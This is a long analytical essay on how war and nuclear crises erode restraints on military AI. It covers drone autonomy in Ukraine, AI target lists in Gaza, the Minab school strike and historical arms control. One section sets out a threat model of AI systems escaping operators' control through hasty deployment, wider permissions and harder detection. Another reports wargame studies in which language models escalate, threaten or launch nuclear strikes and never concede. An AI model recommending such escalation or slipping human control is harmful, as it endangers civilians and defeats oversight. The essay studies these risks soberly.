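Most of these brakes work best when the failure hurts the force that uses the system. A drone pilot can see that the software missed a tank. But if software wrongly lists a civilian as a fighter and an air strike kills him, the force may record the strike as a success.

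### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

The accounts from Ukraine describe several levels of autonomy, which differ in what a person still decides.

| Level | What a person decides | What the software does | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target, and the drone's path until impact | Little or nothing | Drones without onboard guidance |
| Target lock | The particular target | Tracks it and steers the drone if the link fails | The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module |
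| Area search | The area and the kind of target | Finds and selects a particular target there | Drones that search after losing contact |
| No link after launch | Where and when to launch, and what the drone may attack | Everything else | A claimed strike near Bakhmut |

Many Ukrainian drones now have target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays his interview with Business Insider. The operator chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and if the connection fails, the drone carries on towards it. The connection can fail even without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection in a steep dive or sharp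 manoeuvre.

This is a fairly small loss of human control, because a person has still chosen what to hit. But once the link is lost, that person can't call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. A pilot who loses the link to an ordinary drone can't intervene either, but that drone will probably miss.

Letting a drone search an area for its target is a bigger step. The expert who warned UNN about errors on long flights said that an operator could guide a drone to the right area and that, if contact then failed, the drone would search for the target and identify it on its own. A drone that selects and attacks a target this way, without further human action, is an autonomous weapon, although the expert gave the example to explain why operators would remain necessary.

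UNN also quotes a claim that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every video Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. The claim is uncertain because it is hard to tell from a video whether software chose a truck or only followed one a person had chosen.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 combined considerable autonomy with tight limits on its use. Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along the planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and routes beforehand, and military aircraft parked on an air base are much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than a van on a village road is.

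Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that 10 quadcopters with no connection to an operator had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut around August 2024. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. People flew other drones to the area afterwards and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that a weapon with no human in the loop has killed soldiers. His account is plausible, but he works in the industry, and nobody could have watched the attack because the drones had no video link.

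Kempkey and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles before diving at its target, carries Nvidia computer modules to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives to deploy more autonomous drones will remove humans from targeting completely.

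The rules on who authorises a strike are unclear even in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media says that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Perhaps the ministry has an internal rule but no wider policy. If the Bakhmut account is true, the rule came later, allowed exceptions or failed to stop the attack. Zhluktenko's interview supports the more modest conclusion that Ukrainians still largely choose the targets themselves. There is much less public evidence about who authorises Russian strikes.

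Wartime conditions explain this case better than rivalry explains the American policy changes. Engineers added target lock because operators were losing their links to drones every day, and people who use the drones give the same reason. The lost links are real, even though the companies that sell guidance modules benefit from this explanation.

### Target lists in Gaza

Ukraine also uses AI to look for targets in drone video. A system called Avengers flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a 2024 figure from a deputy defence minister, cited by Kempkey and colleagues. That is about 1,700 a day, and a person who has to check so many can't spend long on each, which is also the central problem in the accounts from Gaza.

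Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces are already using new AI tools in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The most detailed public account of the Israeli tools is Yuval Abraham's article *'Lavender'*, which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

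The officers described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

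The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had allowed this after staff examined a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it.

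The officers also described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, the same list would take more than 18 years of full-time work. An army that wants a list that long can therefore give each name very little human review unless it has many reviewers.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Both sides therefore agree that a person approved each target, but disagree about how much that person checked. Without the military's records, outsiders can't tell how often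 an analyst did more than glance at a name.

If the officers are right, the army measured the error rate and accepted it, even though each error could kill a person who was not a fighter, along with his family. Two of the officers said the army also loosened its limits on harm to bystanders. In the first weeks of the war, it reportedly allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, whereas it had previously allowed no civilian deaths in such strikes. The timing, within weeks of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, makes war a much more likely cause than any gradual change in technology.

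Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. His argument fits a 20-second review well but is less convincing as a general rule. He suggests that an operator who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right changes nothing, but if that operator has the authority to reject the target, the people at that address survive. The West Point cadets were also short of time and still resisted most bad advice, although recognising an aircraft is easier than deciding from a name and a score whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

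Gaza also offers some evidence that allies can restrain a military at war. Abraham reported that the army later stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then the bombing had destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza and displaced most of the population, which made the method less useful anyway.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon has not published the report of its internal inquiry, so the details below are what unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry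 told reporters.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

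Staff then fed the site into Maven, the Palantir system, along with other possible targets. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the investigators did not know why.

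Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

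Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeting databases had the wrong location for it. At Minab, Maven may have made such an error harder to catch by shortening the time for review and leading some staff to believe wrongly that the software was doing the checking for them. Ding found a similar problem in the accidents he studied, where developers and users had different ideas of what a system would do.

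The United States created most of the time pressure itself. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than 40 an hour. Staff prepared the first target lists before the war began, when no Iranian attack was forcing them to hurry, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot who is losing signal cannot choose when to act.

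Hegseth had cut one safeguard even earlier. After a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. These teams work out where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The military had learned from its error, but the change didn't last. Hegseth cut several of the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one.

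No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The staff cuts came before the fighting, so they can't be an effect of it. They belong with the peacetime loosening of American rules, though the war showed how much could go wrong without those staff.

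The official response has been slow and contested. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike the same day at Lamerd that killed 22 people. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the administration had at first tried to blame Iranian forces for the Minab school strike, although weapons analysts identified the fragments as coming from a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

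In October 2026, sources told reporters that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing, while officials involved said it had been nearly complete for months. Draft bills in the House and Senate would force the Pentagon to release the report.

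Palantir has moved faster. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If this is right, the software now does something close to what some staff wrongly assumed it did in February, and they may now check even less themselves.

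### How battlefield practice spreads

Armed forces at peace watch these wars closely. Kempkey and colleagues argue that "non-great-power conflict" speeds up the development and spread of military AI, and that this may then make a war between great powers more likely. They call the first effect "close to certain" and consider the second plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest. Their term includes wars between a great power and a weaker state, so it covers Ukraine and Iran as well as Gaza.

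The first claim has good support. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and develop weapons together. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia has used Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, and lessons from their use there have gone into systems that Iran later passed to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other armed forces have moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones since the war in Ukraine showed what drones could do.

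However, much of this evidence is about drones in general, and a drone may contain no AI. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that criminal and terrorist groups have so far gained human skills from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

Wartime practice also spreads to other militaries through doctrine. Hegseth presented his planned Autonomous Warfare Command as a lesson from the war in Ukraine. It is less clear whether the war with Iran influenced the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine. A peacetime military that copies Ukrainian methods may also copy a compromise Ukraine made because it was short of soldiers and under constant jamming.

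The third channel is combat data. Armed forces at peace have few realistic recordings of enemy vehicles under camouflage, in bad weather or seen through a damaged camera, while an army at war that scans drone footage every day collects many. Training software on those recordings could make it more reliable in a similar war, but it might still fail in a city or a jungle. Footage from the front also contains fewer examples of the ordinary civilian life that targeting software needs to recognise.

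Lessons about safety seem to spread less easily than weapons. Horowitz and Kahn believe that armed forces want to learn to use AI safely, but warn that states are fielding it with haphazard policies, if any, and without a chance to learn best practice from one another. There are exceptions, such as the symposium on reducing civilian harm that Central Command hosted in October 2026, which some foreign allies attended. The Minab report would be more useful to those allies, but they cannot learn much from it while it remains secret.

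It is much harder to judge whether the spread of battlefield AI makes a great-power war more likely. Kempkey and colleagues give three reasons why it might. States may strike first if they think AI favours the attacker, leaders may have less time to decide in a crisis, and past arms races between established rivals have been associated with a higher risk of war. But in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, which suggests an advantage for the defender. Arms races also don't reliably cause wars, and much of the current spending might have happened without the war in Ukraine. The paper's ratings describe confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size, so an effect rated "likely" could still be small.

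### Could war lead to a loss of control over AI?

A more speculative part of the same paper concerns loss of control, in which AI systems pursue objectives that their operators can't reliably predict, limit or override. Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways in which smaller wars could raise this risk:

- **Hasty deployment.** Armed forces in a hurry may field systems whose objectives don't properly match their operators' intentions.
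- **Wider permissions.** A state worn down by a long war may use AI in place of officials and officers, and give it access to secret data or the power to issue commands.
- **Harder detection.** Different AI systems may interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and a government may find it costly to remove a system on which it already depends.

They call this the most speculative of their three main hypotheses and don't quantify it. They describe the first path as "plausible and likely" in their detailed discussion but are more cautious in their opening summary. The cautious version is easier to defend, because they admit they don't know whether smaller wars would add more pressure than ordinary competition between AI developers.

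The other two paths could even have the opposite effect. AI might help an overstretched government keep better records and supervise its own forces, and monitoring software might make failures easier to spot. All three paths also require the warring parties to have AI far more capable than the software that guides an attack drone.

The recent wars offer little direct evidence of software pursuing aims of its own. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones near Bakhmut did what their makers intended. The Minab strike began with an outdated record that people failed to correct. The wars do support the part of the argument about people, since commanders under pressure gave software more of the work and spent less time checking the results.

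### Which restraints gave way first?

War first reduced the time people had to understand a decision. In Gaza, according to the officers, it fell to about 20 seconds for each person targeted. In Iran, the time needed to prepare target lists fell from hours to minutes. In Ukraine, people also became less able to stop an attack at the last moment, mostly because jamming had already made that ability unreliable.

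Limits on use had a more mixed record. Israel reportedly loosened its limits on civilian deaths within weeks, while Ukraine used its most autonomous drones where people had already narrowed down what the drones could hit, at least at the Russian air bases. Testing also changed form. Ukrainian units learn from daily use, and the Israeli army reportedly checked a sample and accepted the result. Neither replaces a test of harm to civilians before a system enters service. There is no clear case in these three wars of a force delaying a useful AI system because of its risks, although such a decision would rarely become public.

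Formal human approval survived best. All three forces say that people choose or approve the targets, and apart from the Bakhmut claim, little public evidence contradicts them. Ukraine's reported ban on full autonomy comes closest to a case of an army at war giving up a capability it could use. But approval is the easiest safeguard to keep under pressure, because a commander can retain the formal step while cutting the time for it to a few seconds.

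## What does a crisis between nuclear powers do to restraint?

In a crisis between nuclear powers, a single mistake could start the war that both sides are trying to avoid, whereas armed forces already at war can often correct a mistake before the next attack. Leaders also have very little time. A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than 15 minutes. Defence ministries can find faults in their warning software over years of rivalry or through daily experience in a war, but no armed force has any experience of a nuclear exchange.

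Signals are ambiguous in a crisis. Bombers may take off suddenly to attack, or because their commanders fear losing them on the ground. AI could make such fears worse. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that AI could help conventional missiles find mobile nuclear launchers. A state that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to use them early, even if its rival never meant to attack them.

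During the Cold War, the Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear response because it feared a first strike. Both superpowers also tightened human control for fear of an accident.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that an American first strike could kill them before they gave any order to retaliate. Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later described it publicly. By his account, it would have worked in five steps:

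1. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and tremors.
3. The system would check whether its communication links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
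5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they would launch special rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but the military leadership rejected it. Such a system could have started a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor or a misread explosion, without anyone deciding to. Accounts differ on how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. Their control would have been limited in any case, because they would have been cut off from their commanders and had little to go on except the system's readings.

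Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the Soviet Union more cautious, because a leader who was sure of being able to retaliate could wait to see whether an attack was real instead of launching on the first unclear warning. If he was right, automating one decision protected human judgement in the earlier and more important decision about whether to launch on warning. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on leaders trusting the system, and there is no public case of a Soviet leader waiting because of Perimeter. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack.

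Perimeter, though not AI in the modern sense, shows that fear of a first strike can push a government far towards automation. The Soviet government still kept people in the system.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy soon worried about his own forces as well as Soviet ones. On 22 October he had the military send new orders to the Americans guarding nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy, telling them not to let anyone fire the missiles without his specific authorisation, even under attack. Five days later, Moscow reminded its commander in Cuba that he could not use nuclear weapons without its permission. Each government therefore tightened human control during the crisis without needing the other's agreement.

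Other decisions increased the risk of an accident. The US Strategic Air Command went to its highest alert of the Cold War and kept many nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Leaders also couldn't control everything their forces did. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he held back. If he had treated the shootdown as a message from the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, he would have misread it, because Khrushchev had not ordered it.

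Messages between the two leaders travelled slowly. The Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, and he announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Moscow radio partly to save time. The hotline set up in 1963 in response to this problem was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because written messages are harder to mishear and give the reader time to think. People had suggested such a link before 1962, but the crisis probably explains why the superpowers agreed to it so soon afterwards.

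This confidence-building measure made it easier for a leader to hold back while finding out what the other side was doing, but it did not make either side test anything more carefully.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high, as three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of missiles.

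Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to confirm an attack. He said he had been only about half sure.

His first reason is the best argument for keeping a person in such a post. Petrov could consider whether an attack of that kind made sense, while the satellites could only report what they detected. An engineer could have programmed the system to flag a small attack as a likely false alarm, but only by anticipating this situation. Petrov's role also allowed him to tell his superiors that the machine was wrong.

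But the case doesn't prove that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and even if he had reported an attack, the leaders above him might have waited for radar confirmation. Nor does it prove that people generally judge better than machines, since the crew of the Vincennes had accurate data and still shot down an airliner. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed. An attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at the enemy's command posts, and an officer who dismissed them would have wasted the only minutes available to respond. Much of the detail comes from Petrov's later interviews.

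The record of false alarms is also biased, because if one had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study it. Payne (2026) similarly suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* that the taboo on using nuclear weapons may look strong only because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

### Language models in simulated crises

An officer in Petrov's position today might have a language model to help interpret the warning, and his superiors might have one to draft their options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader with 15 minutes to decide will mostly choose among the options that staff have prepared. Researchers have therefore tested what language models recommend in a crisis. Their experiments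 indicate what an armed force would risk by relying on these models, but they can't show whether a crisis makes it more restrained in adopting them.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, which tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack.

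Rivera and colleagues scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none clearly tended to de-escalate later. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models with safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, and the other two chose them in about 0.2 per cent of actions or less. The model without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They gave the nations conflicting goals, which made some tension likely from the start.

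#### Can simple instructions prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that this alarm was premature. They reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change they tested. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risks cut the score by 28 per cent, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent. Making the model's output less random, without changing the instructions, cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

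This is useful evidence that an operator can influence a model with little effort. However, the test may have been easier than Elbaum and Panter intended. They chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the earlier study. If the two studies' scores are comparable, it initially escalated less, with an average below the 9.78 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in the neutral scenario and far below the 20.87 for GPT-3.5. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, and a commander who thought the cautious instruction was producing weak advice might delete it.

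Instructions can also have unexpected effects. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included these priorities. It may have given the first two more weight than the third.

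*DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), by the researchers behind the Mistral experiment, argues that extreme scepticism could delay adoption and give an advantage to "less scrupulous competitors". This familiar argument from rivalry doesn't show that the models are safe. The article also recommends independent vetting and phased adoption, which are forms of restraint.

#### Newer models, deadlines and nuclear threats

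Payne's tournament comes closest to a crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. To represent accidents, the computer sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

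By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may be too high, because it appears to include every action above a certain level of escalation, including a threat to launch a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

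GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its typical peak was 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000, compared with 175, or nuclear posturing, in games without one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. There were also few games. But if the effect is real, a model that behaves cautiously in an ordinary test might give very different advice in a crisis when time is running out.

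Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used a simpler and much larger test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied details such as which country the model was advising, gave every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

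The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that the answer might change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency did not guarantee caution.

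*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that a small change in a test, such as its language, can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent told nine models that their leaders expected to win a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, and that a nuclear strike would guarantee victory. He ran each version 30 times. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt, 93 per cent when the prompt also instructed it to reason in English, and 37 per cent when the prompt instructed it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

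GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use, by the researchers' own count |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game against a nuclear-armed rival, with a time limit | Every game |
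| Touchent, in English | The last move against an opponent who can't retaliate | Every run |

The measures differ because a game gives a model many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, no single figure here measures GPT-5.2's general tendency to recommend nuclear war.

#### Would armed forces see the same behaviour?

The models in these experiments had no staff to consult, no allies and no way to ask for more information. An armed force using a model would add its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make the model more cautious or less. The games rewarded winning, or gave the models goals that clashed. Real leaders have other concerns, including their own survival. Payne suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back partly because they were afraid, and that a model reasons about nuclear war without that fear.

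Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with people, recruiting 214 national security experts who played the Taiwan crisis in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human behaviour. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon help with targeting. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

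The researchers told some teams of human experts that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the result also raises the worrying possibility that people who care about test results in calm conditions, as the West Point cadets did, pay less attention to them in a crisis, when they have more to think about.

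None of the experiments shows what a commander would do with a model's advice, or how often a model would cause a crisis. The results are still a good reason to test a model repeatedly, with deadlines and varied wording, before a headquarters relies on it in a crisis.

### Which safeguards have to exist beforehand?

Kennedy's order about the missiles in Turkey and Italy shows that a government can strengthen some safeguards in the middle of a crisis. Doing so requires working communications and commanders who obey. A government could also order its forces to switch off a decision-support system or add a second reviewer, as long as its staff could still do the work without the software.

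Safeguards that depend on an enemy's understanding are harder to improvise. During the Cuban crisis, the US Navy invented a procedure for telling Soviet submarines to surface by dropping small explosive charges near them. Washington sent the details to Moscow, but the submarine crews apparently never received them. On 27 October, the crew of one submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo, thought they might be under attack. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. A signal that both navies had agreed on and practised would have been much safer, and the superpowers agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972.

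The hotline was useful in the Middle East war of 1967, when President Johnson told Soviet leaders over it that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, a ship that Israeli forces had attacked, so that Moscow would not misread the flights. But a channel is only useful if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

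Testing has to happen before a crisis because an armed force can't find out in a few hours how a model behaves under a deadline, or retrain officers who have stopped making their own assessments. The time available to a leader also depends on earlier choices about sensors, procedures and where to base weapons. Britain, France and the United States recognised this in 2022, when they promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions and to maintain procedures that give leaders enough time to consider their options in a crisis. China and the United States jointly affirmed the principle of human control in 2024.

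The existing promises mainly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. They contain much less about the software that interprets a warning or drafts the options. A president could therefore make the final decision in person and still rely on advice from a model that nobody had tested for a crisis. Su and colleagues found no governance framework dedicated to AI in nuclear forces, and argue that states should define how much human control they require and which uses of AI they rule out.

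## When did past rivals give up dangerous weapons or make them safer?

Older agreements between rivals have faced serious tests, which the recent promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons have not yet done. During the Second World War, countries that were destroying each other's cities used almost none of their large stocks of poison gas on the battlefield, but they abandoned their agreed limits on submarine warfare.

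Rivals usually compete in weapons without limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines the exceptions, from a medieval ban on crossbows to treaties on cluster bombs. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it changed what states did, even if a few broke it.

### Poison gas and the bombing of cities

In 1899 European powers agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the agreement covered only projectiles. Britain used chlorine itself a few months later, and by the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells.

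Fear of a rival probably hurried Germany into using poison gas. The French army had tried tear gas grenades in 1914 without success, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison gas shell. CNAS also cites gas as a weapon that competition may have brought into use sooner.

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and there were no inspections. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in practice they had only promised not to use gas first.

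That promise largely held in the Second World War, despite extreme hostility between the two sides. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. The United States held back even though it did not ratify the protocol until 1975, so the treaty's legal force can't have been the main reason. Scharre and Lamberth argue that both sides had learned from the previous war that using gas would bring retaliation and little advantage. Troops would notice a gas attack at once, so neither side needed inspectors to detect a breach.

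Luck may have helped too. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German experts believed the Allies probably had them. If Hitler had known they didn't, he would have had less reason to fear retaliation in kind.

States were much less restrained towards people who couldn't retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used chemical weapons against China. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in the Holocaust. In the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran.

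The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further than the protocol by banning the weapons themselves and sending inspectors to verify their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria's government used chemical weapons before and after it joined the convention. Inspections make cheating harder, but a government with little else to lose may still cheat if it doesn't fear retaliation.

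The bombing of cities is a useful comparison because it involved the same countries in the same war. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians from the air, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the city was defended, and Poland could barely strike back.

Britain and Germany were more careful with each other at first. Both told their crews to attack only military targets, though British bombers were so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding city. On 24 August 1940 several German bombers got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and each side believed it was only retaliating.

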